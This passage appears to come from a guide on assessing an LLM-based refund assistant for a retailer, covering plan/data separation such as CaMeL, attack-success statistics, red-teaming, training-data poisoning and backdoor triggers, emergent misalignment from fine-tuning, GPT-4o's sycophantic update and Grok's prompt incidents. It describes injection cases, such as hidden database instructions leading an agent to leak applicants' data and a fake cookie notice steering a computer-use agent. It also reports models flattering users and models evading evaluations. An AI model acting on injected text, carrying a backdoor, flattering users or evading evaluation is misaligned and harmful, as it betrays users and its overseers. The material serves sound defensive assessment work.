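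The refund assistant runs no programs of its own, but isolation still helps. The machine that runs its model has to exchange data with the inbox, the order records and the clerks' screens, but it doesn't need to contact the open internet. Another machine can download software updates and check them before passing them on. If the retailer later lets the assistant open attachments, it should open them in a sandbox with no network access.

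### Separating the plan from untrusted data

The measures so far limit the damage a model can do if it obeys instructions in untrusted text. A more ambitious design prevents such text from determining the agent's actions at all. In 2023 Willison proposed using two language models. A privileged model receives the user's request and decides which tools to use, while a quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted content. The privileged model never sees that content. When it needs something from an email, it uses a name such as "summary 1" in place of the text.

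In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind found a gap in this design and built a system called CaMeL to close it. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in her last email and send him a reminder. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to extract the address. A hostile email could make it return the attacker's address instead, and the reminder would go to the wrong person even though the plan hadn't changed.

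CaMeL deals with this request as follows:

1. The privileged model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the last email, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the email and the address as variables that the privileged model can't see.
3. The interpreter attaches tags to each value. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes these tags as a record of where the value came from and who may read it.
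4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. If Bob's address came from an untrusted email and isn't already on a trusted list, the interpreter asks the user before sending.

The tags follow simple rules, which Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, set out for this family of designs. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. For secrecy, each value has a set of permitted readers, and a value z derived from x and y keeps only the readers that both allow:

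readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

Suppose Ann writes to the retailer, and her email tricks the model into using Ben's order record in its reply. Ann and the clerks may read her email, while Ben and the clerks may read his record. Only the clerks may read a reply derived from both, so the software blocks the reply to Ann. The software doesn't have to detect the attack or interpret the reply to do this.

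The retailer can get much of this protection without a planning model, because its plan is the same for every request and a programmer can write it once. A refund system does not need to solve arbitrary tasks, and removing that ability makes an agent harder to hijack. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper that recommends this trade-off.

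### What the separation achieves and what it costs

AgentDojo tests agents on simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks in which some of the material they read contains attacks. CaMeL's developers claimed that their design "effectively solves" AgentDojo. *SecureClaw* (2026) later ran CaMeL on the same benchmark, and none of 629 attacks succeeded. But CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw, a rival design by the researchers who ran the comparison, completed 59. They also had to adapt CaMeL's software to their set-up, so the result may understate its performance. According to Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, such designs reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%.

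Agents can no longer complete some tasks because the privileged model has to write its program before it sees any of the data. For example, if a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email, the model can't plan the steps, because they are in the email.

CaMeL seems to reduce task success less for more capable models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of cooperating agents with and without CaMeL on 112 industrial tasks. CaMeL reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. On a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. One of the models, GPT-5.5, resisted every attack even without CaMeL. The attacks were a fixed set, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this result as general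 immunity, so it may not mean that the best models can do without such a design.

The remaining 0.2% came from a fault that can leave a group of agents exposed even when CaMeL protects each one, which matters to anyone who buys agents from several suppliers. In a demonstration, one protected agent fetched records of job applicants from a database, a second summarised them and a third sent the summary to a colleague. Hidden instructions in the database had no effect on the first two agents, which treated the records as untrusted. But the third agent received the summary as part of its instructions, so it obeyed it and also sent the applicants' details to an outside address. An extension that passes instructions and data between agents through separate channels reduced successful attacks to zero, but lowered task success on the industrial tasks by a further 3.2 points.

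False data is a harder problem than hidden instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that feed an agent wrong facts instead of commands. They succeeded 49.1% of the time against undefended agents and 25.0% when CaMeL separated the plan from the data but didn't check the tags. Turning on the standard checks only reduced the rate to 23.1%, because the software lost track of the tags when the quarantined model extracted a value. A stricter version stopped every attack, but complete policies would be much harder to write for a real company than for a benchmark. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also argues that CaMeL's guarantee doesn't cover every program an agent might write. An assessor should therefore ask a supplier which version of such a design it runs and who wrote the policies.

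Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen are also hard to protect this way, because they normally choose each click after seeing the result of the last one. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a long plan in advance, with a branch for each situation it could foresee. Their agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could no longer add steps to the plan, but could still use a fake cookie notice to steer the agent into a branch that led to the attacker's website.

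Kolluri and colleagues object that these comparisons make the secure designs look worse than they are. Researchers usually test a protected agent without human help and compare it with an unprotected one that, in practice, would ask for permission before every important action. If software can prove that most actions comply with the policy, people only have to approve the rest. Their agent, which takes the policy into account as it plans, reduced approvals on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with an earlier secure design. They did not test whether people would make the right decisions, but fewer requests should at least reduce the approval fatigue seen among Claude Code's users.

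Whether this separation is worth its drawbacks depends on the task. An agent that can move money or read medical files should probably have it, even if the agent then refuses some legitimate requests. A research assistant with no private data and no power to act gains little from it. The refund assistant can use a fixed plan and lose almost nothing, but no such design will detect a customer who falsely claims that a parcel arrived empty. Detecting that requires evidence from outside the email, such as the parcel's weight when the courier collected it.

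### Testing the boundaries

A drawing shows the intended boundaries, which may not be enforced, so the assessor should try to cross them. From the machine that runs the model, she can send the payment tool an order for $201 and another for $20 without a clerk's approval, and try to connect to an outside server. She can also ask the order database for a record that doesn't belong to the current request. Every attempt should fail and appear in the logs. These tests don't use the model, so the results will still hold if the retailer replaces it.

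She should also ask the retailer to practise stopping the assistant. OpenAI points out that ending an agent's task may leave its credentials valid, and revoking the credentials may not stop work in progress. If an attack begins at 10 p.m., whoever is on duty has to know how to end the task and revoke the credentials.

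## Assessing the model: what tests of the model alone can show

The limits on the refund assistant's connections reduce what an attacker can gain by manipulating its model, but the assessor still needs to know how often an attacker would succeed and how often the model gets a refund wrong with no attacker involved. To find out, she tests the model by itself. She gives it emails and order records, with no clerk or payment tool attached, and compares its drafts with the correct decisions.

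An assessor wants to know how often the model makes mistakes, how well it resists manipulation, whether it has dangerous capabilities, and whether somebody tampered with its training data. Random sampling works well for estimating how often the model makes mistakes, poorly for testing its resistance to manipulation, and hardly at all for detecting tampering.

### What a clean test result proves

Suppose the assessor draws 300 of last month's emails at random, leaving out any that the retailer used for fine-tuning. Some of the clerks' original decisions were wrong, so two experienced clerks reapply the refund policy to each email. She counts the model's wrong approvals and wrong refusals separately, because they lead to different hazards.

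Suppose the model makes no wrong approvals at all. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

For 300 tests, the bound is about 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but a perfect score is still compatible with up to 100 wrong approvals in 10,000 emails a month.

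The assessor can also work backwards from the loss the retailer will accept. At $60 per wrong payment, the retailer's limit of $3,000 a month allows 50 wrong payments, or 0.5% of requests. If she assumes that the clerks catch nothing, she needs 600 tests without a failure to support that limit. If one wrong approval turns up, she needs about 950 tests in total.

Comparing two models takes many more tests. With 300 emails each, a model that fails 1% of the time would make about three mistakes and one that fails 2% of the time would make about six, but chance could easily hide or reverse that gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in failure rates at the usual 5% significance level, she would need roughly 2,300 emails per model, or fewer if she gives both models the same emails.

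These calculations assume independent tests on emails like those the model will receive. If she runs 30 emails ten times each, she gets 300 results but learns about only 30 emails. A sample from July may also miss the kind of emails customers send in January about returning unwanted gifts. If 10 of the 10,000 monthly emails contain hidden instructions, a random sample of 300 will probably contain none, so a clean result gives almost no information about attacks.

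### Attackers who can try again

A fraudster chooses what to write, and a second email costs him nothing. If an attack works with probability p on each try and the tries are independent, the probability that it works at least once in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

An attack that works 5% of the time therefore succeeds at least once in 20 tries with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Measurements on real models rise more slowly than the formula predicts, as the table shows. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and the rest from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Anthropic makes all four models and published the results. The tests differ, so only the last two rows are directly comparable.

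| Model | Success in one try | Success within more tries | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10; 63% within 100 | 38%; 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

A likely reason for the gap is that some test scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time in half the scenarios and never in the other half. The average is 5% per try, but after 20 tries the attacker has succeeded in only 44% of scenarios, rather than the 64% expected if every scenario had a 5% success rate.

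This makes a published average a poor guide to one company's risk. The refund assistant is a single scenario that fraudsters can attack repeatedly, and it could belong to either half. The retailer therefore has to test the model with its own system prompt, emails and order records. The formula can also underestimate the risk, because an attacker who learns from each failure becomes more likely to succeed.

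### How hard the testers tried

A low attack success rate may mean the model is robust or that the attacks were weak. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, shows how much the rate can depend on the attacks used. CAISI is the centre at NIST that evaluates AI models, and "agent hijacking" is its name for prompt injection against agents.

CAISI's staff used AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks on which researchers also tested CaMeL, to attack agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. With testers from the UK AI Security Institute, they then used some of the office tasks to write new attacks for this model. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time on office tasks they had held back for testing. The new attacks also worked in the simulated banking, travel and messaging settings, although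 nobody had designed them for those settings.

Both tests used the same model, which is now two years old, so the 81% is no guide to current models. But the jump from 11% is a good reason to ask whether a model's testers adapted their attacks to it. OpenAI has had the same problem in testing its own models. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so these tests can no longer measure improvement. The company trained an automated attacker to find weaknesses that the tests miss.

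CAISI also looked at five malicious tasks separately. The average success rate rose from 57% with one try per attack to 80% with 25, but the tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. The retailer should likewise measure "approve a false claim" and "reveal another customer's address" separately, because an average could hide a high rate for the more harmful one.

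Even for a single model, "success rate" can mean several things. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack usually counted as a success only if it caused a harmful action and left no sign of it in the agent's final answer. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 0.5% of attempts succeeded, the lowest rate in the competition, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. In a later test of 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one of the models, 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5. The 4.7% in the table comes from another test, which used only strong attacks.

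These figures are consistent with one another. The 0.5% includes every clumsy first attempt, so it would badly understate what a skilled attacker could achieve. But the competitors could see the agent's whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, an advantage few real attackers have.

### Results for current models

Gray Swan published the newest independent results in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon failed within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time and that Anthropic's models did almost as well. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*,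 Gray Swan says that it pays for these public tests itself and controls the conclusions.

Open-weight models generally did worse, and the retailer uses one. If the attacks were independent, a 64.7% success rate within 15 attacks would mean about 7% per attack, and 94.3% would mean about 17%. The 5% assumed for the refund assistant may therefore be too low, at least against skilled attackers. Switching to a hosted model might reduce successful attacks considerably. The financial savings would depend on what an attacker can still reach after the changes to the architecture.

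Newer or more capable models aren't necessarily more robust. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between robustness and scores on a test of scientific knowledge. In *INFUSE* (2026), another test of prompt injection, GPT-5 obeyed injected instructions in 26.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% for the smaller GPT-5-Nano and 12.6% for the newer GPT-5.4. The rates also depend on how runs are judged. Across all the models, a language model judged 19.6% of runs to be compromised, while a simpler automatic check flagged 15.4%.

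A model can also resist an attack but fail to complete its legitimate task. In the same test, Claude Haiku 4.5 seldom obeyed the attacks, but its success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when attacks were present. A refund assistant with this weakness might never pay a fraudster but still mishandle an honest customer's claim because a delivery note contained an attack.

Whether an attack succeeds also depends on what it instructs the model to do. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested attacks hidden in documents that models use to write compliance reports. With GPT-4o, an older model, 30% of attempts to override its task succeeded, as did every attempt to make it falsify the report. A fraudster who wants a refund needs a false statement in a draft, so a test limited to overriding the model's task would miss the main threat.

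The assessor can borrow attacks for her own tests, but the results depend on which models those attacks have already broken. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, while none of those that had broken the weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Testing only with attacks that broke weak models could therefore make a moderately robust model look safe.

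### Dangerous capabilities

Developers also test whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, for example by building a weapon or breaking into computers. A retailer can't repeat these tests and has to rely on the developer or an outside institute. Finding a dangerous skill is stronger evidence than not finding one, because testers may miss a skill if they don't ask in the right way. Attackers have often found ways around a model's safeguards, so a refusal during testing doesn't prove that the model will always refuse.

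Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 is an example of what developers report. Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known chemical or biological weapons but not with new ones, and releases it with extra biological safeguards. The card also reports that the model matched or exceeded the earlier Opus 5 on every cybersecurity test in the document.

For the refund assistant, the assessor asks whether the retailer's use of a model gives anyone a dangerous new ability. Anyone can already download the assistant's open-weight model, so a criminal gains little by reaching it through the refund inbox. A hosted model with stronger skills could give strangers such an ability if the assistant sent them free-form replies, because they could use the inbox as an unsupervised chatbot. Limiting the assistant to fixed replies would prevent this.

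### Poisoned training data

Poisoning means planting harmful examples in the data a model learns from. One purpose is to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase.

Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a certain share of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing a trigger followed by gibberish, into the training data.

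With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally, but the attack failed with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned existing models, even after they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

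The study doesn't show that anyone can easily plant a useful backdoor in a commercial model. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and teaching a model to approve false refunds for one retailer might take more examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors survive the safety training that developers normally do before release. In a related experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

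The study does show why ordinary tests are poor evidence that a model has no backdoor. The assessor's 300 emails would almost certainly not contain the trigger, so a model with a backdoor could pass with no failures. The 1% bound would still hold for ordinary emails, but a fraudster who knew the trigger could use it in every email he sent. Guessing a phrase close to the trigger might not help the assessor either, because the researchers' models mostly behaved normally when a phrase only resembled it.

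Checking the hash of the downloaded weights would reveal whether somebody had replaced the file, but not whether the developer had trained on poisoned text. The assessor should ask the developer where its training data came from and record what remains uncertain. A fraudster is more likely to target the retailer's own fine-tuning data, which he can influence just by sending emails.

### Reading a system card

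A system card is useful to the retailer only if the developer's tests resemble the retailer's use. The assessor should first check that the card covers the exact version she would use, then look at the conditions of each test.

Safeguards are one condition that varies. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the additional protections in its products, so a customer who has those protections may get better results. Other customers may get worse results. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the company's website, where a system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt. A retailer that uses the API and writes its own prompt can't assume it will get the website's results.

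The task matters at least as much. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when it operated a graphical interface. With safeguards switched on, 57.1% of attacks on the graphical interface still succeeded within 200 attempts. The refund assistant reads emails and does not code or operate a graphical interface, so the assessor should look for a test in which the model reads untrusted text and must make a decision.

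The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. By the earlier formula, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is 2.3%, and even this assumes that future attacks will resemble those in the test. The result is impressive, but a company whose agent visits thousands of websites a day can't treat it as proof that the problem is solved.

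Developers also differ in what they publish. In spring 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported injection results for four kinds of use, with repeated attempts for several of them. OpenAI gave a single score for one kind of use, based on known attacks, and Google published no results for its Gemini 3 models. A missing figure doesn't show whether a model resists injection, but a customer can ask for it. Comparing figures from different documents is risky even when the tests have the same name, because Gray Swan planned new scenarios for each round of its competition. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds up to August 2026.

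### Is safety a property of the model?

Some researchers doubt that tests of a model can show whether it is safe. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument in 2024 in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures people to a harmful website. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, and the harm is in the page behind the link. Because the model has no access to that page, its developer could stop it from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing any emails.

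They conclude that defences against misuse should be mainly outside the model, for example in email scanners. They recommend judging a model by the risk it adds beyond what people can already do. They also recommend red-teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers, to get early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They prefer outside testers because a developer has an incentive not to look for misuses it can't prevent.

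Their claim is narrower than the title. The essay is about misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection. They also accept exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements against either don't help. Narayanan and Kapoor don't call work on models useless, so the two sides are closer on this point than their titles imply, and they disagree mostly about how common the exceptions are.

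Open-weight models support O'Keefe's position. Once a developer has published the weights, it can't monitor users or close their accounts. Its only remaining control is the safeguards it built into the model before release, and others may be able to remove those. Biological weapons are a harder case. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that the relevant information was already online and that the difficult part was laboratory work. That work is still an obstacle, but Anthropic's assessment of Opus 5.5 suggests that a model's own abilities now deserve more weight than Narayanan and Kapoor gave them.

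In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) explain part of the disagreement by distinguishing two kinds of safety work. Upstream safety deals with what a general-purpose model can do, before anyone has chosen a use for it. Downstream safety, the older engineering tradition, starts from the harm a particular product could cause in a particular setting. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home must not press too hard on a frail resident, while in a factory the most important safeguard may be a way to switch it off before maintenance.

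Engineers have tried to assess parts without knowing how they will be used, and McDermid and colleagues report that this is difficult even for an electric motor. One car may have a motor at each front wheel and another at the back, while another has motors only at the back, and the engineer has to consider every possible arrangement. A language model has far more possible uses, but McDermid and colleagues think that knowing a model's abilities and limits could still help in assessing a product. The retailer would use a system card in this way.

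The table shows where each position fits best.

| Risk | What a test of the model can establish | Position that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Content that is harmful in any context | How often the model produces it | O'Keefe: intervene in the model |
| Help with biological weapons | What the model can explain or plan | McDermid and colleagues: upstream tests, followed by controls on access |
| Phishing | How well the model writes | Narayanan and Kapoor: defend the places that attackers target |
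| Wrong refunds | How often drafts are wrong | McDermid and colleagues: downstream assessment of the whole process |

Prompt injection belongs in more than one row. A model that obeys fewer hidden instructions is safer in almost any system, so its resistance is useful to measure. But the damage when it does obey one depends on the system, and can range from the loss of $200 to the loss of a customer database.

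### Red-teaming the model or the system

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) at Carnegie Mellon University argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that testers should attack whole systems, because real attackers use whichever weakness is easiest to exploit. In the literature review they rely on, none of the 69 papers on conventional cybersecurity red-teaming described an attack on an AI component. All 99 papers on AI red-teaming did, but none reported exploiting the ordinary software around the AI component.

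They add that safe components can form an unsafe system, as happened with EchoLeak, and that the right controls can keep a system secure even when some of its components are not. They also describe the opposing view, that AI differs so much from other software that it needs its own testers, rules and channels for reporting flaws. AI specialists can find weaknesses in a model that a network engineer would miss, but this is a reason to put both in the same team.

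In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) propose starting the assessment before anyone builds the system, by asking whether the task needs AI at all, and continuing it until the system is retired. Tests of the model would be one part of this process.

For the refund assistant, the retailer could hire two testers for a week and ask them to obtain either a refund they aren't owed or another customer's address, using any method the managers have approved in advance. The testers might try hidden instructions first and then find that guessing a clerk's password is easier, a weakness that testing only the model would not reveal.

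The two findings also need different fixes. The retailer can change the password the same day and check that the old one no longer works. Sinha and colleagues note that many weaknesses in AI models have no known fix, so further training may stop the testers' email but not a modified version of it. The testers' report should therefore recommend a control outside the model for every successful injection.

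## Assessing fine-tuning, prompts and settings

The developer of the refund assistant's model tested the weights it released, with its own prompts and settings. The retailer has since changed all three, so the developer's results may no longer hold. The assessor can check by running the same tests before and after each change.

### What each change does

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common low-cost method of fine-tuning, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, note that training less than 1% of a model's parameters this way can greatly improve its performance. But the model also uses the added weights when answering on subjects the training examples never mentioned, so a small addition can have wide effects.

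A system prompt changes what the model reads without changing its weights, and this can affect its answers a good deal. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) measured how often GPT-3.5 Turbo gave seriously harmful answers to harmful requests. Before any fine-tuning, the rate was 1.8% with one system prompt and 5.5% with another. But a prompt can only make some answers rarer. It can't guarantee that the model won't give them.

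Temperature, the setting for chance, works on the scores that the model gives to each candidate for the next word. If word i has the score zᵢ, the software picks it at temperature T with probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Suppose a draft depends on one word, and at temperature 1 the model would write "refuse" 90% of the time and "approve" 10%. At 0.5, approvals fall to about 1%. At 0, the software always takes the highest-scoring word, so the model never approves. A fraudster who sends the same claim ten times would have a 65% chance of at least one approval at temperature 1 and about a 12% chance at 0.5. Qi and colleagues set the temperature to 0 to reduce randomness, and a test like theirs would count this claim as safely refused.

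Context length is the maximum amount of text the model can receive at once. If the retailer sets a low limit to save money, the program that assembles the text has to cut some of it when an email is long. If it cuts from the beginning, it removes the refund policy first, and a fraudster can cause this by pasting ten pages of complaints into an email. Tests with short emails would not reveal the problem.

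The tools enabled for a model change what it can read while it works. In July 2025 xAI explained some strange answers from its model Grok 4 in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes. The model has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet and found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". In a test without the search tool, the same model could not have arrived at that answer this way.

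### Safety lost through harmless fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues tested whether ordinary training data could weaken a model's refusals. They wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta and OpenAI prohibited, and had GPT-4 score every answer from 1 to 5. They then fine-tuned two models on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used sets of harmless instructions and answers, and repeated the test with the same system prompt. The table gives the share of answers with the worst score.

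| Model | Fine-tuned on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Safety consistently fell more in four categories, including fraud and deception, than in the others. Mixing in examples of refusals helped, but it only brought GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate after fine-tuning on Alpaca down to about 20%. Filtering out bad examples doesn't help when the training data contains none. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that harmless samples pass every screen for toxic content, and that earlier studies found as few as 100 of them could severely degrade safety.

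These models are three years old, and newer results are more mixed. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four small open models on five harmless datasets and asked each version 1,840 unsafe questions. Safety generally worsened in the first two passes through the data and then improved. The two largest models, with 8 billion parameters each, ended about as safe as they had started.

Their study also describes a measurement error that could easily occur with the refund assistant. Models they trained to give yes/no or multiple-choice answers often replied to the safety questions with a single character. The automated judge labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe, counting a loss of ability as a loss of safety. If the retailer trained its model to write only "approve" or "deny", a standard safety test might produce an alarming score that meant very little. Neither study measured resistance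 to prompt injection, which matters more for this system, so the assessor should repeat her injection tests on the fine-tuned model in its normal format.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also produce bad behaviour that appears nowhere in the examples. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming answers that contained security flaws, with no warning to the user. When they asked the resulting model about unrelated subjects, it sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or expressed a wish to take over the world. They called this effect emergent misalignment and did not find it in a version trained on secure code.

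The size of the effect depends heavily on which questions are asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original researchers found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had picked afterwards for showing interesting behaviour, but 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The lower figure better indicates how widespread the behaviour was.

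Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the misalignment in GPT-4o, then tested 12 open models by comparing a version of each trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both of two training runs. The misalignment appeared late, after the models had learned most of the task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training earlier avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the skill.

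Researchers have made some progress on the cause. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) linked the effect to patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to a "toxic persona". Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the origin of such patterns in four open-weight models and found recurring stories about villains and domination. When they strengthened a single pattern in a normal model, up to 62% of its answers were misaligned, which is good evidence that the patterns help cause the behaviour. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could partly predict a model's alignment scores from its internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning, so some of the susceptibility seems to predate that fine-tuning.

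The remedies are less certain. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reported that fine-tuning on a little harmless data reversed the misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found a recovery just as quick, but traced most of it to differences in the length of the training answers. It also found that minor properties of the data could determine whether misalignment appeared.

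*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) is the most important follow-up for an assessor. It describes a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. On the usual questions, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3% when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of program code. Further training on up to 10,000 harmless conversations also produced models that passed the usual tests but failed those that resembled code.

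Another of their experiments used data closer to a retailer's, because the good and bad examples looked alike. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. This model would have passed a general safety test, so the assessor needs test cases that resemble the doubtful part of the training data.

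### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Large developers also misjudge their own changes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The problem was clear by Sunday, and that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

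The update generally did well in OpenAI's standard tests. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. No test in the release process measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' response.

The A/B test was very unlikely to catch this failure because people tend to like flattery. The retailer would make the same mistake if it judged a new version by customer satisfaction, since an assistant that approved every claim would score very well.

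OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes each looked beneficial but together weakened the training signal that limited flattery. One of them rewarded answers that users had given a thumbs-up. An assessor should therefore test the exact combination that will go live, even if each change has passed separately.

### The changes to Grok's instructions

Grok also answers posts on the social network X when users mention it. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes xAI's statement that somebody changed this bot's prompt without authorisation on 14 May 2025, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the person got around the company's review process. xAI promised to publish its prompts, prevent employees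 from changing them without review and monitor answers around the clock.

Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Czopek (2025) notes in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over the 4 July weekend xAI had added a published instruction not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". In a statement reposted on the page *Groks instructies*, the Grok team instead blamed a software update late on 7 July, which it said had added a set of old instructions to what the model read. The update was live for 16 hours.

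The team said it had tested the model alone and then with its prompt and tools. Those tests could not show how the bot would behave with extra instructions added later through the code. The model had not changed, so repeating the tests of the model alone would have found nothing.

The team then experimented with the instructions to find the ones responsible. One of the three it identified told the bot to reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging". A reviewer might well have approved that line, but in a thread full of hate speech it led the bot to reinforce what other users had written. Reading a prompt is therefore a poor substitute for testing it on the kind of text the bot will receive.

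This is the company's explanation, and the instruction added over the holiday weekend may also have contributed. Members of Congress asked xAI which checks it had introduced after May and whether its tests before the updates had shown any warning signs (*Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2025). A customer could ask any supplier both questions after an incident.

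### Testing before and after every change

The retailer needs one version number for the whole configuration: the weights, the system prompt, the settings, the list of tools and the program that assembles the text. The system should record that number with every draft, along with the full text the model received. The program can also compute a hash of the standing instructions just before each request and stop if it doesn't match the approved hash. This check could have caught both changes xAI described, unless whoever made them could also alter the approved hash.

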